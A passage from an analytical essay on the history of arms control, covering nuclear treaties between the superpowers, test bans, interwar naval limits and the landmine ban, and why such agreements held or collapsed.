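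None of this released any member from its obligations. The treaty has no end date, inspections continue under separate agreements, and a final document would have been a political statement rather than a new law. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed, and the treaty survived. In 2010 the members agreed on a 64-point plan, but the nuclear powers neglected much of its section on disarmament. The number of countries building bombs is a much better measure of restraint than whether a conference reaches agreement.

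The failures suggest that members would struggle to repair the treaty if they needed to. After the discoveries in Iraq, governments agreed on wider inspection powers within about six years. They seem unlikely to do so now, when they can't agree on a paragraph about Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process is becoming irrelevant.

### Allies that might want their own bomb

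The next countries to build nuclear weapons could be allies or partners of the United States. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research centre in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In March 2025, after France offered to discuss extending its nuclear protection to European allies, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran built a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

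Such talk doesn't commit anyone to building a bomb, and some of it is a way of asking for more American protection. In 2023, after South Korea's president had suggested that the country might build its own nuclear weapons, the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In polls, support for a South Korean bomb tends to fall when the questions mention sanctions or the loss of the American alliance.

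Some US allies could build nuclear weapons quickly if they changed their minds. Japan's governments have long renounced the bomb, but the country has about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for roughly a thousand bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. Inspectors would probably notice if Japan diverted any of it. Responding would be harder, because the strongest threat the United States has ever made to an ally in this position is to stop protecting it. That threat worked on South Korea in the 1970s because South Koreans still believed the United States would protect them, but it would have little effect on an ally that wanted a bomb because it had lost that belief.

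## American and Russian limits on their own nuclear arms

The superpowers could threaten South Korea or Taiwan into giving up a weapons programme, but nobody could do the same to them, and each could destroy the other within hours. Even so, at least one treaty limited their nuclear arms at all times from 1972 until February 2026. This is the clearest test of whether rivals can restrain themselves. It belongs on the second step of the centralisation scale because only the two parties could enforce their treaties.

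### Why both sides agreed to stay vulnerable

In the 1960s both countries were developing interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was under pressure to build such a defence, and to build more missiles to get through any Soviet one. He wrote that the Soviet Union would feel compelled to do the same, and that both countries would then face "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes the letter as the start of the process that led to the first limits.

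Kosygin wasn't persuaded at first. When the two men met that June, he argued that defences save lives and that the missiles were the real problem. His argument overlooked how a defence can help a country that attacks first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each. A defence with 200 interceptors would be almost useless against all 1,000. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 800 of the other side's missiles on the ground, the same interceptors might stop the remaining 200. The other side would know this, so in a crisis it would be tempted to fire before it lost its missiles.

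The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 removed this danger by keeping both countries vulnerable to retaliation. A 1974 amendment limited each to 100 interceptors at a single site. In the example, at least 100 of the 200 surviving missiles would get through. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota. The United States closed its site in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

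Neither side had to trust the other much, because a nationwide defence needs enormous radars that take years to build and cannot be hidden. Each side could expect to notice a violation long before it mattered. The Soviet Union did break the treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the rules did not allow one. American satellites found it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the unfinished radar. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the two countries negotiated their next major agreements while this dispute was still open.

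### Counting missiles from space

The 1972 agreements had no inspectors. Each side relied on what the treaty called "national technical means", mostly satellites, along with radars and listening posts outside the other's borders. Photographs were enough to count missile silos, which are large and take a long time to dig, and submarines, which have to sit in a shipyard while they are built.

The two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. Garwin and Sagdeev note that the treaty set a precedent by openly accepting this kind of monitoring. The Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane in 1960 and had called satellite photography espionage in the early 1960s.

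The promise not to conceal anything shortened the detection lag. Without it, a government could legally have put a roof over a building site, and its rival would have had to find out what was underneath before it could object. Once both governments had made the promise, the roof itself was a violation, so a rival could complain or start preparing its response on the day it saw the roof.

Satellites couldn't show what was inside a missile's nose, however. To learn how many warheads a missile carried, each side watched the other's test flights and recorded the radio signals that the missile sent back to its engineers. The Soviet Union later encrypted some of these signals, which Egel and Vaynman count as a violation of SALT II, a second agreement, signed in 1979.

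### How the race moved from launchers to warheads

On the day they signed the treaty on defences, the two countries also signed a five-year freeze on missile launchers, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 launchers on land and 950 on submarines, and the United States 1,054 on land and 710 on submarines. The Americans accepted the smaller numbers partly because the freeze didn't limit bombers, of which they had more, or the number of warheads on each missile. They were ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads and aiming each at a different target.

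The freeze counted launchers because satellites could see them. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers and could multiply its warheads without adding any:

| American missiles | Launchers | Targets they could hit with one warhead each | Targets they could hit by the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| On land, converted to three warheads | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| On land, not converted | 504 | 504 | 504 |
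| On submarines, converted to about ten warheads | 496 | 496 | about 4,960 |
| On submarines, not converted | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 7,270 |

The Soviet Union followed a few years later. It eventually put ten warheads on each of its 308 largest missiles, for a total of 3,080.

Putting several warheads on each missile was worse than an ordinary increase in numbers because it made striking first more attractive. A planner might aim two warheads at each enemy silo to be sure of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one and ends up weaker than its victim, but a single missile with ten warheads can destroy five. The Soviet Union could in theory have aimed two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos using only 211 of its 308 largest missiles. A first strike still wouldn't have been safe, because American submarines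 would have survived to retaliate, but the fear of one shaped American politics for a decade. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, explain that the danger persists because leaders who expect to lose their missiles in a first strike may feel pressure to launch them early.

In 1970 the two governments had a chance to prevent the deployment of missiles with multiple warheads. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, but not production, and asked for on-site inspections. It had already tested multiple warheads, so the ban would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but not tests, which would have let it catch up. Neither accepted the other's terms, and the United States put its first missiles of this kind into silos that June. Henry Kissinger, who had led American policy on the talks, said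 in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about where multiple warheads would lead.

A ban on testing missiles with multiple warheads would have been fairly easy to monitor, because each side could watch the other's missiles in flight. Once the tests were over, satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. SALT II, which the US Senate never ratified, eventually set a limit of 1,200 on missiles with multiple warheads. The United States had 1,046 at the time and the Soviet Union had 752, so both could build more.

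Presidents often won the support of generals and senators for arms limits by funding weapons that an agreement left out. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, complained that the administration was using the talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures", as Perkovich recounts.

### Inspectors and deep cuts

In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up all their land-based medium-range missiles. According to Perkovich, the official behind the idea, Richard Perle, wanted to win support in Congress for new weapons by appearing to pursue arms control. Six years later, to general surprise, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed.

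The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of these missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, visited the bases they had come from, and lived beside one missile factory in each country for 13 years. The Soviet leadership had decided by then that it needed less secrecy than it had previously thought.

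A complete ban on a type of missile is easier to check than a limit, because finding a single missile proves a violation. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, an inspector who finds one can't tell whether the limit has been broken until all the others have been counted.

Inspections made it possible to limit warheads as well as launchers. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side's long-range forces to 6,000 warheads, though it counted them by fixed rules. New START, which came into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections.

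The American stockpile has fallen from about 31,000 warheads to roughly 3,700, and the Soviet, now Russian, stockpile from about 40,000 to roughly 4,400. Both have shrunk by almost nine-tenths. Treaties explain only part of the decline, since the biggest cuts came as the Cold War ended and both governments wanted to save money. Some cuts were made without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied with similar steps eight days later. These steps were fast, but nobody could verify them. Russia kept many more short-range weapons than the United States did, and in February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, called this an "intolerable disadvantage".

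### Whether political upheaval opens the way

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), asks why rivals agree on limits at some times and not at others. Her data cover about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states over the same period. She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests, makes its rival less sure what to expect from it. The rival only has to become less certain that things are as bad as it thought, without necessarily believing that they have improved.

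To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agreement is worth 6 to a state if its rival complies and −10 if the rival cheats. Inspections subtract 1 from the agreement's value, partly because they expose secrets, but they reduce the loss from cheating to 2 because the state finds out in time.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value without inspections | Value with inspections | Best choice |
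|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2 | 4.6 | Agreement without inspections |
| 60% | −3.6 | 0.2 | Agreement with inspections |
| 90% | −8.4 | −2.2 | No agreement |

A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat won't sign any agreement. If upheaval lowers that to 60 per cent, the state still expects cheating, but an agreement that includes inspections is now worth the risk. Vaynman calls this path "risking". On the other path, "hedging", states that used to rely on informal trust become less sure of each other, so they write their understanding down and add light monitoring.

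The 1987 treaty is Vaynman's opening example of risking. On 10 September that year, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to decide how much inspection to demand, and they argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The Soviets also had doubts. Gorbachev's advisers had written in late 1986 that Reagan was in a "serious position" after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in Congress. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped produce the treaty.

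The case fits Vaynman's argument, but there is a simpler explanation: American officials may have agreed because they had learned something about Gorbachev, rather than because they had become less certain. By September 1987 he had been in power for two and a half years and had made real concessions, including dropping his demand that a deal on these missiles also restrict American missile defences. The 1972 agreements came after Leonid Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union for more than seven years, though Vaynman accepts that stable governments sometimes reach agreements too.

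Changes of government can also end restraint. President George W. Bush announced in his first year in office that the United States would leave the missile defence treaty, and President Trump left the 1987 treaty in his third.

### How the treaties ended

Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The treaty allowed this if a party judged that its "supreme interests" were in danger. Russia was complying with the treaty, but American officials wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties to it.

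The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it and the United States kept cutting their arsenals for another 16 years. In 2018 President Putin unveiled several new weapons that he presented as ways around American defences. Russia tested one of them, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, in October 2025 and said it had flown 14,000 kilometres. China is also expanding its missile force, partly so that enough missiles would survive an American attack. Russia and China are doing what Johnson's letter predicted, although American defences are still far too small to stop a large Russian attack.

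The 1987 treaty ended after Russia cheated. Inspections had stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it. The United States withdrew in August 2019, after trying for five years to change Russia's position. American officials also complained that China, which the treaty didn't bind, had built large numbers of missiles of the type it banned. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the treaty as unfair for similar reasons, since a state that thinks the balance has shifted against it will be tempted to cheat or leave. He thinks Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them.

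New START's limits outlasted its inspections, which stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. American officials thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. They still had "high confidence" that it had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

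The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and in January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires". The treaty expired on 5 February, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limit on their nuclear arms.

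### What the three powers have done since

Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Six days after New START expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). If both do, they will return to the first step of the scale, parallel restraint without a treaty.

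Either country could abandon this restraint quickly. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, each has more than 1,700 deployed warheads and at least as many in storage. The deployed figure exceeds New START's limit of 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Many existing missiles have room for extra warheads, so either country could deploy more without building new missiles. *Life after New START*, an essay on a site that tracks Russia's nuclear forces, predicts that the United States will add warheads and Russia will follow. It suggests that American opponents of Putin's offer feared people would get used to the idea that warhead numbers can stay under control without a treaty.

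Each side's actions are also harder to track. The treaty had required both countries to share data on their forces, and Kristensen and Korda note that outside researchers have now lost this source. Each country can still count the other's launchers by satellite, but once again neither can look inside the other's missiles to check how many warheads they carry.

The United States wants any new agreement to include China, which had about 620 warheads in January 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 by 2030, and China already has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than either the United States or Russia. China refuses to take part in disarmament talks at this stage, arguing that the countries with far larger arsenals should cut first.

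Three-way limits are difficult even in principle. Two rivals can agree to have equal numbers of warheads. But if the United States wanted as many as Russia and China combined, because it might have to fight both, and each of them insisted on matching the United States, the only number that would satisfy all three is zero. Real governments may compromise, but Perkovich describes much the same conflict between what Washington thinks it needs and what the other two would accept.

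On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and proposes that the three countries, with Britain and France, first freeze the size of their forces. Reciprocal visits to nuclear sites may be easier to agree on. The United States was pressing China to accept them in October, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

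### The ban on nuclear tests

Limits on testing have lasted longer than limits on the weapons themselves. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space, all of which could be detected from a distance. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so a complete ban would have needed inspectors. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the three countries left underground tests out of the agreement.

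The partial test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed the arms race, because the tests moved underground. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in history took place underground. The 1972 freeze on launchers had the same weakness, since both agreements restricted only what the other side could easily see.

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, each by its own decision. France and China carried out their last tests in 1996, and that September the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 179 countries have ratified it. But it can't come into force until 44 named countries have all done so, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia (which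 withdrew its ratification in 2023). The only countries known to have tested since 1996 are India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed the treaty. North Korea's last test was in 2017.

The treaty's monitoring network is already running, although the treaty is not in force. Its stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for shock waves, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network can detect any explosion at least as large as about 500 tons of TNT, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Near known test sites, seismologists can sometimes detect explosions of only a few tons.

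The disputes are therefore about very small tests. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor that day from the direction of Lop Nur, China's test site about 450 miles away. The American government alleges that China muffles its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. A cavity in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton test might register as 8 to 15 tons. China called the accusation groundless. The head of the monitoring organisation said its data were not enough to determine the cause, and Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute a test (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

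Inspectors might be able to find out, but the treaty allows them in only once it is in force. The United States and China have both prevented this by not ratifying it. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the American government set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled tests.

A hidden test this small would be of fairly little use. According to a 2012 study by the American National Academies, explosions below 100 tons can help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons can help to improve designs. A country that wanted to prove a powerful new warhead would probably need a larger explosion, which the network would detect, so a ban with this gap can still prevent most of what it is meant to prevent.

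The greater danger is that a state will resume testing openly. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear because the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing warheads, and because countries regularly test missiles without a nuclear explosion (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). A few days later the energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then told his officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations. As of October 2026, no state was openly violating the ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

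The United States has good reasons of its own not to be the first to resume nuclear testing. It has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so China would learn far more from a new round. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, agreed that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up.

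## Warship limits and the landmine ban: agreements that states left

New START ended on a date fixed in advance, but states can also leave an agreement early. Some members left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, and later the ban on anti-personnel landmines, just as danger was growing. Most left lawfully, by giving notice.

### The bargain of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building large new battleships. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, about 1.9 million tons in all. Fifteen were American ships under construction, on which the United States had already spent about $330 million.

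The three accepted most of the plan. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, which was almost finished, so Britain and the United States got new ships in compensation. The treaty (copy at the National Library of New Zealand) let the Americans complete two more battleships if they then disposed of two older ones. France and Italy also joined, and the five countries signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It stopped nearly all battleship building for ten years and limited each navy's total tonnage. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added limits on smaller ships.

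| Country | Battleship tonnage (1922) | Ratio | Heavy cruisers (1930) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 18 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 12 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | Did not accept a limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | Did not accept a limit |

The three largest naval powers each had good reasons to sign. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American ships. Britain was deep in debt and could not outbuild the richer United States. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy and would still have lost a shipbuilding race against American industry.

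Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Its planners thought that a fleet had to be 1.5 times as large as the defending one to attack safely. The American fleet would be 1.67 times as large as Japan's under the 60 per cent limit, but only 1.43 times as large under a 70 per cent limit. But American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, and they learned that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if it had to.

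In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications at their bases in the western Pacific, such as those in the Philippines and Hong Kong. An American fleet sent to attack Japan would therefore have had no strong base nearby.

### How the competition moved to cruisers

The 1922 treaty limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns each, but it did not limit their number. Few existing cruisers were that large, so states built new ones up to the limit. By 1930 Britain had built or started 15 cruisers with eight-inch guns, and Japan had built or started 12. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

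The treaty also let navies convert some of the condemned hulls into aircraft carriers, and so helped to produce the ships that would replace battleships. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Spies could count the ships in a harbour but couldn't tell how much they weighed. Several of Japan's heavy cruisers were about a tenth over the limit. Italy's *Zara* class was heavier still, as British dockyard workers discovered when one of the ships came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. The Americans relied on a loose reading of a clause about modernising old ships to justify two carriers that were 3,000 tons over the limit. The excess weight didn't change the naval balance much, because it didn't give any country more ships.

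Japan planned a more serious evasion that was legal at the time. The London treaty set separate limits for cruisers with eight-inch guns, known as heavy cruisers, and those with six-inch guns. Japan gave its *Mogami* class six-inch guns but designed the ships to take larger ones, which it fitted after the treaties had lapsed. This design shortened the time Japan would need to exceed its heavy cruiser limit, without adding any heavy cruisers to the official count.

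### Japan's withdrawal and the race that followed

Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and the London treaty made them angrier. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had accepted the treaty. Hamaguchi died the next year. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. By 1934 its navy was demanding equality with the United States and Britain, and both countries refused.

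The Washington treaty was due to run until the end of 1936, and to continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, which Time magazine reported the whole world had long expected. The members held the conference that the treaty required within a year of the notice, but Japan walked out in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France then signed another treaty without Japan. It limited the size of ships but not their number, and it let the parties build larger ships if outsiders did.

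Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the old limits ended. Japan began the *Yamato* that November. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. The Japanese navy had ordered design work on it two months before Japan gave notice. In July 1940 Congress voted to expand the American fleet by about 70 per cent.

Japan insisted on being free to build warships without treaty limits, then lost the arms race that followed. The ratio that Japanese officers had considered humiliating had also limited the United States, which was much richer. In late 1941 Japan's navy had about 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but its planners expected that to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Some Japanese leaders took this as a reason to fight soon.

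### Whether the treaty delayed the race

Historians disagree about how much the naval treaties achieved. Eric Edelman, a former American defence official, reviews the debate in *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), written for the Washington research institute CSBA. Edelman thinks the Washington treaty slowed a race that was about to start. He credits this partly to a companion treaty on China, which was meant to ease the rivalry behind the shipbuilding. But he agrees with the historian Robert Kaufman that arms limits "will fail without corresponding political détente".

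The strategist Colin Gray went further, arguing that the states most in need of arms control are the least likely to agree on it, because the quarrels that make them arm also prevent agreement. On this view, the treaty merely reflected a time when nobody wanted, or could afford, an arms race. The United States didn't even build up to its limits in the 1920s, and the Depression then made it easy to extend the pause in battleship building to 1936.

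The cruisers are the best evidence against Gray's view. Governments that had supposedly run out of money or interest spent heavily on these ships, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, so they probably would have built some battleships too. They also destroyed ships they had partly paid for, including an American battleship that was sunk when about three-quarters complete. Between 1922 and the end of 1936, the three largest navies began only two battleships, both British, which the treaty specifically allowed.

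But a battleship cost far more than a cruiser, so the cruisers don't prove that governments could have afforded the fleets they planned in 1921. The arms race that the treaty prevented was probably smaller than its supporters claimed. The treaty also did nothing to stop Japan once Japan's leaders were willing to pay for an arms race.

### What the landmine ban achieved

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or touches a tripwire, often decades after the war has ended. By the mid-1990s, talks on restricting them had stalled because every country had to agree. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to bypass those talks and return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

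Members of the landmine treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remain legal. The treaty has no permanent inspectorate, and members mainly report on their own compliance.

Axworthy got a strong treaty quickly by bypassing the objectors, who could not veto it but could stay out and keep their mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, North Korea and South Korea have never joined.

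Even so, the ban's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the anti-landmine campaign's yearly report. About 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. The report now lists 12 that make them or haven't ruled it out, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, before the ban existed, and didn't resume until it sent some to Ukraine in late 2024.

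Much of this restraint was easy because rich countries had other weapons and many poorer ones wanted the mines out of their fields. Russia, the country that most worried its neighbours, gave up nothing, and outside estimates put its remaining stock at about 26 million mines.

### Why five European countries left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the ban. They said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed on 1 April. The treaty requires six months' notice:

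- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June and left on 27 December 2025.
- Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026.
- Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026.

The armed forces of Finland, Latvia and Estonia had recently seen little need to leave the landmine ban. In 2022 the Finnish forces described anti-personnel mines as neither critical nor necessary. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces said that mines do little against mechanised infantry, that troops have to watch minefields day and night, and that more modern weapons work as well or better. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that there was no need to leave.

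A counterargument came from the war in Ukraine, where Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023. Anti-personnel mines make it harder for soldiers to clear the larger mines that stop tanks. But most of this evidence was already available when the Latvian and Estonian commanders gave their advice. The ministers may also have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would use any means of defence.

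All five countries joined the ban while Russia remained outside it, so they had never relied on Russia to give up its own mines. They accepted a one-sided restraint because an invasion seemed unlikely. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and was among at least 22 members that expressed concern about the withdrawals.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way. If a country is at war when its six months' notice ends, it stays bound by the treaty until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia.

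The treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine invoked a general rule of international law that lets a state suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that it had joined the ban relying on the promises in the Budapest Memorandum. ICBL-CMC reply that the general rule does not apply in armed conflict. The article they cite is less clear and says only that the law of treaties does not prejudge questions raised by the outbreak of hostilities. Their stronger argument is that the ban was written for wartime. It forbids mines under any circumstances, with no exceptions for a country that has been attacked.

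By then Ukraine's compliance was in doubt. It still had almost 3.4 million mines that it should have destroyed by 2010. Human Rights Watch had reported in 2023 that Ukrainian rockets scattered mines around Izium while Russian forces occupied the city, and videos from 2024 and 2025 appear to show Ukrainian drones dropping mines. Ukraine said that it was investigating and that it complied with its obligations.

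### The reply from the ban's defenders

Supporters of the ban mostly argue that mines will hurt the people they are meant to protect. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the yearly report, said that clearing mined land can take decades and enormous resources (Landmine Monitor (2025)). The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross denied that newer mines are safe. In June 2026 the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked states to recommit to the ban (Global Issues, *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026)).

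None of them could offer Finland or Estonia the extra protection from Russia that those countries wanted. No member imposed a penalty, and ICBL-CMC found the public reaction "relatively muted".

The ban still has 162 members, after Lebanon joined and five states left. The withdrawals were the first in the ban's history, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will start making mines. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but the withdrawals didn't cause this. About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the ban, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

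### Why an exit clause attracts states and weakens agreements

Both departures were lawful. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the warship limits, and the five European countries gave six months' notice before leaving the landmine ban. Japan was itself the rival that no longer accepted the limits, whereas the European countries' rival, Russia, had never been bound by the ban. In both cases the technology was also easy to bring back. Japan kept its shipyards and naval designers throughout the treaty years, although a battleship still took about four years to build. Mines are far quicker to make, and in 2024 a seller in Ukraine was offering them for about $2.50 each.

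A right to leave makes restraint less risky, so more states will accept it. Suppose a state expects eight calm years followed by two dangerous ones. Under the agreement, it would gain 2 units of benefit in each calm year, because it saves money and its neighbours hold back too, but lose 10 in each dangerous year. If it could never leave, signing would be worth 16 − 20 = −4, and it would refuse. If it could leave on six months' notice once danger came, signing would be worth 16 − 5 = 11. It would accept any notice period shorter than about 19 months.

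The other members then get eight years of restraint they would not otherwise have had, but they lose it for most of the two years when they want it most.

Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that states unsure how an agreement will turn out prefer to sign for a trial period. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which at first had a limited term because West Germany and Italy did not want to accept it permanently.

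Stricter exit rules give members a reason to leave earlier. Under the Washington treaty, a country that feared war could wait, because a member at war could suspend most of its obligations. The landmine ban does not let members leave during a war, so a country that fears one has to withdraw while still at peace. Finland's prime minister announced the country's withdrawal in April 2025, while saying it faced no immediate military threat.

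The landmine ban's exit clause didn't hold Ukraine to the treaty either. Without a world enforcer, such a clause can make leaving unlawful, but it can't make a state stay when its leaders think its survival is at stake. It can still give other states time to react. Japan gave its rivals two years' notice that the warship limits would end, whereas a state that cheats in secret gives no warning.

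## What separates the cases that held from those that did not

The notice period doesn't explain which agreements lasted. Members of the warship treaty had to give two years' notice, and the limits ended after about 15 years. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty need give only three months, and in 56 years only North Korea has left. (The United Nations doesn't recognise that departure as legitimate, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but North Korea still has its bombs.)

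The table compares eight cases on conditions that might matter more. The entries on gain and harm are rough judgements. Years run from the date an agreement took effect until it ended, or until December 2026 if it had not ended by then. For warships, the count starts at signature.

| Case | Gain from defecting | Substitutes | Detection lag | Distinguishability | Capable states | Who punished violations | Harm from one violation | Years held | Worst breach |
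|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Low so far | Bases and oilfields elsewhere | Short for a base or mine, long for a survey | High for bases, low for surveys | Few | Nobody | Small | 65 (weapons), 28 (mining) | Russian oil surveys |
| Biological weapons | Low for the United States, high in Soviet eyes | Nuclear weapons, for some | 14 years (Soviet programme) | Low | Many | Nobody | Potentially enormous | 51, but never in the Soviet Union | Soviet programme |
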